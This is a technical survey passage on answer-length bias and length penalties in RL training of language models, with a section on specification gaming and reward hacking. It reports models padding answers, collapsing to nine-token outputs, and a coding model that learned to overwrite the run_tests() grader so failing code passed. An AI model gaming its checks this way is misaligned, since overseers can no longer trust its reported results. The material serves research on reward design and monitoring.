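They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times, for 600 updates per run. The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, and on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. The last column gives the model's average stated probability that its TriviaQA answer was right.

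| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average tokens | TriviaQA | MMLU | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 61% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 61% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 62% | 84% |

Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became less accurate and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues explain that phrases expressing doubt take up tokens and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them. In tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 23 percentage points less often when the right answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure".

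There is good evidence that the penalty did harm, because the runs without it stayed at the original model's accuracy and confidence. The evidence that pressure moved to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. A model that got worse at recalling facts without adjusting its confidence would look much the same. The researchers did not test whether the reward model rewarded confidence in the trained model's answers. The four runs at the highest penalty varied a lot, with a 95% interval for accuracy of 29% to 52%. Sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user objects, did not change significantly.

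Corrections can also fail to reduce length bias itself. Post-hoc reward calibration, a method from 2025, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the same five reward models. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 answers to a maths problem, the correction lowered one model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. The activation-based method reduced the same-prompt correlation to 0.04, so it does seem to matter whether the bias is measured among answers to the same prompt, where the selection happens.

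Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can determine how a fix will turn out, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. They construct four cases in which all such scores are identical and only the model that training starts from differs. One case ends in a clean success, one in a success with a side effect, one in substitution and one in overcorrection. A developer can tell them apart by measuring the trained model's own answers, including features that the fix did not target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none whose developers reported all of these measurements.

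### Do people want the extra length?

Longer answers often contain more information, and people may prefer them for that reason. If so, part of the slope on length correctly reflects what people want. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of length from that of content by having GPT-4 compare altered answers with its own ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times in a row, which tripled their length without adding information, won less than half the time. Answers stretched with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers with more detail on the topic beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

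GPT-4 was therefore not rewarding length itself. But three copies of the same text are easy to spot, and padding learned in training may be subtler. Hu and colleagues also measure information by entropy, a measure of unpredictability that rises with word count, so the comparison of detailed and concise answers can't fully separate content from length.

They asked people to judge too, first against ordinary GPT-4 answers and then against GPT-4 answers of similar length.

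| Answer style | Human win rate, ordinary comparison | Human win rate, similar length | GPT-4's win rate, ordinary comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 70.2% |

People disliked concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, so the preference is not just an artefact of automated judges. Matching lengths moved each human win rate about halfway to 50%. But a longer reference answer also has more content, so this doesn't show whether people had been responding to length or to content.

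Hu and colleagues applied the same length matching to Tülu 2 models, which were trained directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This training lengthened the 70-billion-parameter model's answers from 184 to 267 words and raised its win rate against GPT-4 by 8.3 points, or 7.0 points at matched lengths. The smallest model gained 4.7 points, or 3.2 at matched lengths. Matching removed less than a third of the gain in these two models, but most of the reward gain on WebGPT.

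Bu and colleagues, whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, found that trying to remove the influence of length altogether, through either data balancing or a two-part score like *ODIN*'s, more than doubled the error rate on prompts that call for longer answers. Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length score but weights it according to the prompt. The resulting policy won 37% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 28%, while writing shorter answers.

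*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance, because much of the judges' apparent skill had come from picking the more informative answer.

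Training against such a judge can make answers more complete but worse overall. In a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, also summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, a language model scored answers against a checklist, with 90% of the weight on things an answer should include. Longer answers met more of these criteria. After GRPO training, judges who did not see the checklist rated the model about one point higher on completeness, on a seven-point scale, but lower on factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. This was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

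## Training on right-or-wrong answers: when added length helps and what length penalties do

In this section, a step is a token, and the main reward comes from checking the final answer. This check alone neither rewards nor penalises extra tokens, so developers often add a length reward or penalty, which can make answers too long or too short.

### Telling useful length from drift

Extra length is useful if a shorter answer would have failed. Researchers can't observe this for a single answer, so they compare models that had similar training but write different amounts. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model, with ordinary GRPO and with GR³, their method, which reduces the reward for longer answers. They also tested a public model from *DLER* (2025), which was trained from the same starting model but with truncation as the length penalty. In the table, tokens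 per right answer is the average length divided by accuracy.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Average tokens | Tokens per right answer | MATH-500 | Average tokens | Tokens per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 13,213 | 25,200 | 92.1% | 3,994 | 4,300 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 19,400 | 92.1% | 5,006 | 5,400 |
| GR³ | 60.1% | 7,923 | 13,200 | 94.0% | 1,764 | 1,900 |
| *DLER* | 49.5% | 3,272 | 6,600 | 93.2% | 1,650 | 1,800 |

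GRPO caused length drift on MATH-500, making answers 25% longer but no more accurate. On the harder AIME problems, the same training made answers shorter and more accurate. Averaging the two benchmarks could have hidden the drift.

On MATH-500, GR³ and *DLER* produced answers of similar length, and their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. On AIME, *DLER* used half as many tokens per right answer as GR³ but solved fewer problems than the model did before training. A model can lower its tokens per right answer by stopping early on hard problems, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy.

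A rising truncation rate shows that more answers are reaching the length limit, but not whether the problems require longer answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, became more accurate when its developers raised the limit. A rising repetition rate is stronger evidence of drift toward degenerate outputs, because repeated text rarely adds anything to a solution.

Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers is informative only among attempts at the same problem. If longer attempts are right more often than shorter ones, the added length probably helps. If they are wrong more often and answers still get longer during training, the update rule may be the cause, for example by dividing the loss by length.

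### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, repeatedly trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, changing only how the training controlled length. They plotted each trained model's accuracy against its average answer length. In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell.

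The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. Its best version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The version without the penalty therefore used over twice as many tokens per right answer. Truncation may explain part of its lower score, since training cut answers off at about 16,000 tokens.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on four mathematics benchmarks, under three length-control methods, and on programming tasks. The evidence from Qwen3-1.7B is weaker because the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised one. Picking the best of several settings also makes the peak look a little higher than it is.

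To find out why accuracy fell, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked the most common one. It was right more often as length grew, even where single answers had become less accurate. Longer reasoning moved the model toward the right answer but made its answers more scattered. If six of ten answers are right and the other four all differ, a majority vote is right, but a single answer is right only 60% of the time.

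The best length therefore depends on how a developer uses the model. Tokens beyond the peak are wasted if the developer samples one answer, but may still help if the developer samples many and takes a vote.

### Runs that paid for length

In Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, the researchers trained mathematics models without an answer key. A response earned 1 point for presenting its result in a valid format, plus a length reward that depended on $x$, the length as a fraction of the maximum:

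$$R_\text{length} = \begin{cases} 1 - (1 - x/p)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\ 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

The reward peaks at $x = p$, which was usually 0.5, and falls to −1 at the maximum length. Responses with an invalid format could receive a total reward of at most 0, whatever their length.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 36.6% before training and 53.0% after training with an answer key. More than half of the lead over the answer-key run comes from solving two more problems on the 30-problem AIME. Training with an answer key worked better for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Llama model. Xin and colleagues conclude that the training mostly brought out skills the models already had.

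Answers shortened for the first 30 updates, then grew by 14% as accuracy improved, so at least some of the growth was probably useful. Repetition fell sharply within the first 15 updates and stayed low. It also fell in the answer-key run, so the drop doesn't show that the length reward prevents repetition. In both runs, it fell mainly because the model stopped writing the box for the final answer over and over. In one later answer, the model repeatedly wrote that it would solve the problem again and then copied out the same equations.

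Two other versions of the reward failed. Xin and colleagues tried adding $x$ itself to the correctness reward, as earlier researchers had done. By update 54, 52.9% of answers hit the length limit, and accuracy had dropped badly. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, a 500-token answer gets 0.16 for its length. If half of such answers are right, their average reward is 0.66, whereas a truncated wrong answer gets 1. The model can therefore score higher by always writing to the limit. When the researchers moved the peak of the curved reward to $p = 0.1$, answers kept shrinking, and accuracy declined after an early rise.

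In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts, and gave each response a length reward of 1 point if it had between 150 and 400 tokens and 0 otherwise. Some models padded their responses with blank lines or repeated identical reasoning steps. The paper warns that training can collapse permanently if nobody corrects this, but doesn't report how often it happened.

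Much of the difference between these runs comes from how each reward values an additional token. Under the linear reward, every additional token raises the reward, so length grows until it reaches the limit. Under the curved reward, each additional token raises the reward by less until the peak, then lowers it. Under the threshold, a 140-token response gains nothing from one more token, even a useful one, but gains a full point from ten more tokens of any kind. The starting models also differed. The mathematics models already wrote long solutions, while Sinha and colleagues saw padding most often in small models that did not reliably explain their reasoning.

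Their remedy was to give half a point to responses of at least 100 tokens and the full point from 150, so that the models could lengthen their reasoning gradually. They also gave no reward to responses with more than five line breaks in a row. Such a penalty catches only filler that its designer anticipated. A model could still repeat a step in different words, as in the runs by Cheng and colleagues, where near-synonyms probably evaded a text-matching detector.

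### When a short wrong answer beats a long right one

The simplest way to discourage length is to subtract a fixed amount per token. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) writes this reward as

$$R = C - \lambda T$$

where $C$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. It warns that a large $\lambda$ can make the model collapse into short, wrong answers.

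Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. The table compares this penalty with three alternatives, using a length limit of 16,000 tokens.

| Answer | Subtracted penalty | Brevity bonus for right answers | GR³ | Penalty near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| right, 12,000 tokens | −0.20 | 1.08 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
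| wrong, 500 tokens | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong, 14,500 tokens | −1.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.63 |

With the subtracted penalty, the quick wrong answer scores higher than the long right one. Its score is also above the group average of −0.25, so training reinforces it, and more strongly than the long right answer. A wrong answer outscores a right one whenever the right one is more than $1/\lambda$ tokens longer, which is 10,000 tokens here.

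A much smaller gap can be enough to make the model stop trying while the outcome is still uncertain. By the theory section's rule for continuing, more reasoning pays only if

$$\text{increase in the chance of a right answer} > \lambda \times \text{extra tokens}$$

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token incurs a penalty of 0.0001, another 5,000 tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. If they would raise it from 10% to 40%, guessing immediately gives a higher expected reward.

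Fatemi and colleagues object to per-step penalties for a similar reason. The penalty has to be large enough to affect the model's decisions, but small enough that a long solution is still worth finding. Problems need different amounts of reasoning, so no single value suits them all. They prefer discounting, which makes a correct answer worth less the longer it takes but never makes a wrong answer worth more for being short.

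Capping the total length penalty prevents a wrong answer from outscoring a right one. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracts a penalty proportional to length, up to 0.5. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a right answer still scores at least 0.5 after the penalty, and a wrong one scores at most 0. This worked well on a task with two possible answers. The paper suggests that such a penalty may be harder to balance in long-form writing.

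### Why small penalties can have large effects

Reducing $\lambda$ does not always help, because GRPO's normalisation enlarges small differences in reward. The effect is strongest when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because their rewards then differ only by length. When the length penalty is subtracted from the reward, four right answers of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small $\lambda$ is. These advantages are about as large as those that right and wrong answers get in a mixed group.

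Such groups are common on easy problems. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 answers are entirely right.

Li and colleagues tested a subtracted length penalty at several strengths. In every case, answers quickly became shorter and task performance fell. They note that the length term enters the advantage even when the right-or-wrong marks provide little information.

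### Rescaling the reward with GR³

GR³, which Li and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, T_i/\bar{T}}$$

Here $R_i$ is the original reward for answer $i$, $T_i$ is its length, $\bar{T}$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the length penalty. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model can't raise its reward by making wrong answers shorter. Comparing each answer's length with the group average also allows longer answers on hard problems, where all the answers tend to be long.

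Normalisation could still turn small differences in length into large advantages, so GR³ has two safeguards. It leaves out groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward. It also sets $\alpha$ to the largest value at which a right answer of average length almost always has a non-negative advantage, which was 0.33 in the main experiments. At $\alpha = 1$, answers became much shorter, but accuracy improved little.

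Another experiment compares GR³ with fixed length limits and with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies only to right answers. All the results come from update 800.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Average tokens | MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
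| Right answers only, strength 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Right answers only, strength 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The fixed limits mainly hurt accuracy on hard problems, whose solutions are long. The penalty on right answers lowered accuracy on the easier MATH-500 by up to 27 percentage points but did not hurt accuracy on AIME. This penalty applies only when the model answers correctly, so it mostly affects easy problems.

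GR³ also shortens only right answers, so this can't be the whole explanation. Arora and Zanette's penalty measures each answer's length relative to the spread of lengths in its group. Once the answers are almost equally long, a difference of ten tokens can count as much as a thousand did before. GR³ measures length relative to the average, so small differences stay small. It also leaves out groups in which every answer is right, where normalisation would enlarge those differences again. Li and colleagues did not test these differences between the two methods separately.

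The GR³ paper suggests that GR³ is more accurate than GRPO because shorter answers concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. This is plausible, but the experiments don't separate this effect from other effects of shortening, such as fewer truncated answers.

### Penalising only right answers

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several "lazy" length penalties that apply only once the model is accurate. Short-RL penalises length only in right answers and switches the penalty off if accuracy in the batch drops. ASRR starts to penalise length only after the model reaches a target accuracy.

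Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether exempting wrong answers from the length term matters in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 updates and gave right answers a brevity bonus of $0.3(1 - T/L)$, where $L$ is the maximum length. In three of five runs, they also added a length term of varying weight to wrong answers. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per answer. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens.

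| Weight on wrong answers | Update 400 | Update 800 | Update 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stable run | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.0% (2,977) | 84.4% (2,255) |
| 0, collapsed run | 87.8% (2,778) | 67.8% (970) | 59.6% (591) |
| 0.01 | 87.8% (2,879) | 65.4% (1,005) | 65.8% (901) |
| 0.05 | 88.0% (3,366) | 62.8% (832) | 61.8% (991) |
| 0.10 | 86.8% (3,874) | 82.8% (1,812) | 66.2% (1,453) |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, and Lee and colleagues conclude that this term is the main cause. The table only weakly supports that conclusion, because one of the two runs without the term collapsed about as early as the run with a weight of 0.01, and a larger weight delayed the collapse. The paper's description of the term is also inconsistent. The formula penalizes short wrong answers most, but Lee and colleagues explain the term as if it penalized long ones most. The formula fits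 the order of the collapses better, because a penalty on short wrong answers would slow the shortening.

The brevity bonus, which all five runs shared, may therefore have been enough to cause the collapse. Even in the stable run, outputs were still getting shorter at the end, and accuracy had fallen about four points from its peak.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation caps any advantage at $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.9 for a group of 16 answers, so advantages can't grow without limit as the answers become equally long, contrary to what Lee and colleagues argue. The more likely problem is that the pressure to shorten answers doesn't weaken as the differences in length become trivial.

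Other evidence on penalising length in wrong answers is mixed. Li and colleagues tried the length reward from Kimi k1.5, which penalises long wrong answers as well as long right ones, and training collapsed. But in experiments by Nohara and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base got its best AIME result with ALP, which also penalises length in wrong answers. ALP makes the penalty per token smaller on problems the model rarely solves, so it puts less pressure on the model to give up on them. Those runs also lasted only 180 to 480 updates, far fewer than the runs by Lee and colleagues, so training might still have collapsed later.

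Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives the bonus only for right answers, adjusts the length budget to the recent average length of right answers, and weakens the bonus when accuracy falls. On MATH-500, it cut length by 62% and kept accuracy close to the original model's.

### Penalties near the length limit

DAPO's penalty leaves most answers alone. If the limit is $T_\text{max}$ and the penalty zone before it has a width of $B$ tokens, the method adds

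$$S(T) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T \le T_\text{max} - B \\ (T_\text{max} - B - T)/B & \text{if } T_\text{max} - B < T \le T_\text{max} \\ -1 & \text{if } T > T_\text{max} \end{cases}$$

to the reward. In the example with four answers, the zone covers the last 4,000 tokens, so only the 14,500-token answer loses reward. The penalty discourages truncation but does nothing about drift below 12,000 tokens, where a padded right answer earns as much as a concise one.

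A hard cutoff with no penalty zone can shorten answers much further, but it reduced accuracy on difficult problems in the runs with fixed limits. *DLER* attributes this loss to inadequate training techniques rather than to the penalty itself, and reports that better optimisation with a simple cutoff beats more complicated penalties. The results from Li and colleagues support this on MATH-500, where the *DLER* model became more accurate with less than half the tokens, but not on AIME, where it lost about three points. *DLER* also describes a version that addresses this weakness by allowing longer answers on hard questions.

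A LessWrong post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, describes GRPO runs with length penalties on two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The trained models took more shortcuts, but when a question came with a hint, their reasoning reflected their use of the hint more faithfully. This faithfulness improved in proportion to the reduction in length. The effect persisted when comparing only answers of the same length, and the researchers don't yet know what causes it.

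### From very long answers to nine tokens

Answers can also shrink to almost nothing when the reward has no length penalty. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The model gained 3 points for a right prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It also gained or lost half a point for each of two format markers, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. The reward did not measure length or the quality of the reasoning.

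Near update 24,000, the responses became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level. The model now wrote only the required markers and its prediction.

The reward makes this outcome unsurprising. A response that reaches the limit without a prediction earns at most −3, whereas a random guess in the right format averages +1. Once long responses started to fail, the reward strongly favoured short ones. The task also didn't require written reasoning. The same model reached 77.1% accuracy when the researchers trained it to output only the label, compared with the 72.7% the paper lists for the type of training that led to the nine-token responses.

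The researchers wanted explanations they could read, but the reward checked only for the markers around them. The nine-token model therefore failed, even though it did very well on accuracy and tokens per right answer.

Mule and colleagues then penalised responses under 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for moving away from the original model. The model padded its responses by repeating three or four sentences before its prediction. The minimum length in the chart experiments also produced filler.

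It worked better to fine-tune the model on a small set of explanations from research papers before training it with DAPO and the original reward. The model kept writing coherent reasoning and reached 71.4% accuracy. Dr. GRPO reached the same accuracy after the same fine-tuning, but the model's reasoning shrank during training, often to a superficial claim such as one idea being more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

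## Case reports of specification gaming and what they share with length drift

Agents moved in circles to collect small rewards long before language models padded their answers. In this section, a step is one move by an agent or, in the language-model examples, one line of reasoning.

### Three agents that looped

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public table of such cases, one reward function rewarded the agent for staying upright and getting closer to the goal, but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to circle the goal in a stable loop, because each lap earned reward for some of the same progress again without the agent having to arrive.

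Suppose the agent rides in circles with a radius of 10 metres, and the goal lies 4 metres from the centre. Its distance from the goal then varies between 6 and 14 metres, so each lap earns the reward for 8 metres of progress. If the agent lost as much reward for moving away as it gained for moving closer, as in potential-based shaping, a lap would earn nothing.

Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa, an algorithm that estimates the reward each action leads to and doesn't use policy gradients. The incentive to loop comes from the reward, so changing the training method would not remove it.

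The same table attributes a soccer case to the 1999 paper in which Ng, Harada and Russell proved their theorem on shaping. A robot received a reward for touching the ball, which was meant to help it learn the game. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible, because every touch was rewarded whether or not the ball went anywhere useful.

The best-known case of an agent looping for reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players. OpenAI had assumed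 that the score would reflect finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. But by OpenAI's account, the points were the agent's only reward. The shaping theorem covers rewards added to a reward for the real task, and here finishing the race earned no reward. Making the target rewards potential-based would have given every route the same total, which would have removed the incentive to circle but left no incentive to finish the race.

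OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly all people would try to finish the course. But in the gridworld experiments, agents given a positive imitation reward looped until the time limit, even though the expert finished every episode.

The padded answers in the run by Gao and colleagues follow the same pattern as these cases, with lines of text in place of laps or touches. Their model's failure is more striking than the boat's in one respect, because a right answer would have earned the model a bonus, while the boat lost no reward by never finishing.

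### Ending early, or never ending, to avoid a loss

*Specification Gaming Examples* also lists agents that cut an episode short. In the game Road Runner, an agent killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. It is unclear from the one-sentence entry whether losing the life also sent the agent back to the start of level 1. If it did, the agent could have collected that level's points again, which would make this partly a loop.

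In a clearer case, developers evolved computer players for a strategy game by a selection process that tended to eliminate losers. Several players developed ways to crash the game, because they could not lose a game that crashed. A language model penalized for each token has a similar incentive when a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one.

In Tetris, a program called PlayFun did the reverse and paused the game forever just before it would have lost. Ending the game would have counted as a loss, and the theory section's rule implies that continuing for no reward is better than stopping with a penalty. A rule based only on the average reward per step would predict no pressure to lengthen or shorten the game, because that average is zero while the game is paused.

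### When a proxy can be hacked

A reward that stands in for the real goal is called a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when improving the proxy could make the real result worse. Let $J_1$ be a policy's average return under the true reward and $J_2$ its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

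$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three rooms equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never leaves the owner worse off, so the pair of reward functions is unhackable. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

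For length drift, the proxy reward is the total step reward and the true reward is a correct final answer. In the opening example, a policy that always writes the 5-step correct answer has a proxy return of 4.0 and a success rate of 100%, while one that always writes the 50-step wrong answer has a proxy return of 8.5 and a success rate of 0%. This pair of rewards is hackable because the proxy return is higher for the policy that is always wrong.

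A large bonus for right answers can fail to solve this, because a model samples its answers and gets only some of them right. This can happen even if the bonus puts every right answer above every wrong one, as a bonus of 200 does when answers have at most 100 lines and each line scores at most 1. Suppose one version of a model is right 60% of the time and writes 5 lines that score 0.8 each, which gives it an average reward of 124. Another version is right only 50% of the time but writes 100 such lines, which gives it a higher average reward of 180. In general, padding worth $P$ can make up for a drop in the success rate of up to $P/B$, where $B$ is the bonus. Here the 95 extra lines are worth 76, so they can make up for a drop of up to 76/200, or 38 percentage points.

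Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If policies may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or if one gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because such small changes remain possible.

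With a finite set of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward without ranking any two policies in the opposite order. The bonus of 200 is an example if there is only one prompt and each policy always gives the same answer to it. A neural network falls between a finite set and the set of all policies, because it samples its answers but cannot represent every policy. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it exactly, but two versions like those above are enough to make a proxy hackable.

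Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. A right-or-wrong reward with a small length penalty is also hackable by this definition, so a developer can't use the label to determine which of two imperfect rewards is safer.

Their discussion of training order is more informative about length drift. They worry that simple behaviours with a high true reward but a low proxy reward can appear early and lead developers to trust the proxy. Short correct answers fit this description well. A pretrained model already writes some, and training on the summed step scores then moves it away from them.

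*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes a less strict definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. It is hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as

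$$J_r(\pi_{\tilde{r}}^*) < J_r(\pi_\text{ref})$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy, and $\pi_{\tilde{r}}^*$ is the policy with the highest proxy return.

This definition separates cases that look alike on a plot of answer length. Gao and colleagues' trained model was less accurate than the reference, although it may not have reached the proxy's optimum. Li and colleagues' GRPO run lengthened MATH-500 answers without changing accuracy, which is length drift without the drop in true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues require.

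If hard problems lead to answers that are both long and wrong, summed step scores may correlate negatively with correct answers even before training. The sum would then not meet the definition's correlation requirement for a reasonable proxy, and the failure would count as a badly chosen reward rather than reward hacking.

### Where length drift fits in the catalogue

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming. They describe several causes, and for each one the table gives a case from their catalogue and a comparable case involving answer length.

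| Cause | Case in the catalogue | Comparable case with answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Badly designed shaping reward | A boat circles to hit the same targets | A model adds empty lines that each earn a small score |
| Incomplete description of the outcome | A robot arm flips a block to raise its bottom face instead of stacking it | A model pads its reasoning with blank lines to reach a minimum length |
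| Errors in a learned reward | An agent fools a reward predictor in Pong by bouncing the ball back and forth | A model writes longer answers because a judge scores them higher |
| Wrong assumption about the environment | A simulated robot hooks its legs together and slides along the ground | A student avoids its own end token because the teacher uses a different one |

Many other entries are loops, and some take considerable skill. In Qbert, an evolved player baited an opponent into following it off a cliff, which earned enough points for an extra life, and repeated this forever. The closest match to padding is probably an agent in Elevator Action that stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over. The reward was small, but easy to get and always available.

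Some length drift doesn't belong in the catalogue of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Dividing the loss by answer length can make wrong answers longer, but the longer answers score no better, so the model isn't gaming the specification. A distilled student that loops isn't gaming it either, because it would score best by copying its teacher.

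The catalogue also can't show how common each of these failures is. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna explains that the list merges earlier collections and invites readers to submit interesting examples. The list is meant for clear hacks, not merely suboptimal solutions, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing went wrong. A burning boat is far more likely to be listed than a model whose answers grow by a quarter, so length drift could be much more common than its share of the entries suggests.

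A study with a fixed number of trials avoids part of this problem. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Pan's group designed those proxies to investigate reward hacking, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary development.

### Padding compared with overwriting tests

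Recent coding models exploit their graders in ways that depend on how the grader works. *Steering RL Training* describes using GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, and a loophole let the model's code replace that function with its own. In every run without a countermeasure, the model learned to do this within about 80 to 100 updates. Some of its replacements returned without checking anything, and others printed the test values instead of comparing them with the correct results.

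In the final evaluation, 79% of the model's answers failed the real tests and passed only its own. In another 14%, the model solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. The researchers had varied the function's name in this evaluation, so the model had not just memorised the name.

Before training, the model attempted this trick in only 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per update, only about one update in five would contain an attempt. Policy-gradient training can't reinforce an action that the model never samples, so the exploit could spread only after the model happened to sample it. Answer length, by contrast, varies in almost every batch. If each extra line earns a reward, training can favour longer answers from the first update. This requires no new behaviour and no information about the scorer.

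Padding is also easier to predict than the LeetCode loophole. A developer can calculate before training whether a filler line would raise the total reward, as in the examples above. To find the loophole in advance, someone would have to notice that the model's code runs after the test function is defined and can overwrite it.

Average length, truncation and repetition are easy to monitor alongside accuracy during training. The researchers had to run each answer against the original tests to detect the overwritten ones.

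This contrast weakens once a developer tries to block padding. Near-synonyms probably evaded the repetition detector of Cheng and colleagues, exploiting a weakness in the check much as the coding model did.

*Steering RL Training* also compares countermeasures. When the researchers used a monitor that identified every hack and penalized each one, hacking stayed near 0%, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. When they lowered the monitor's accuracy to 70%, the penalties still reduced hacking but hurt coding performance, probably because they also applied to some honest answers. Length penalties have a similar weakness because they apply to solutions that need to be long as well as to padded ones.

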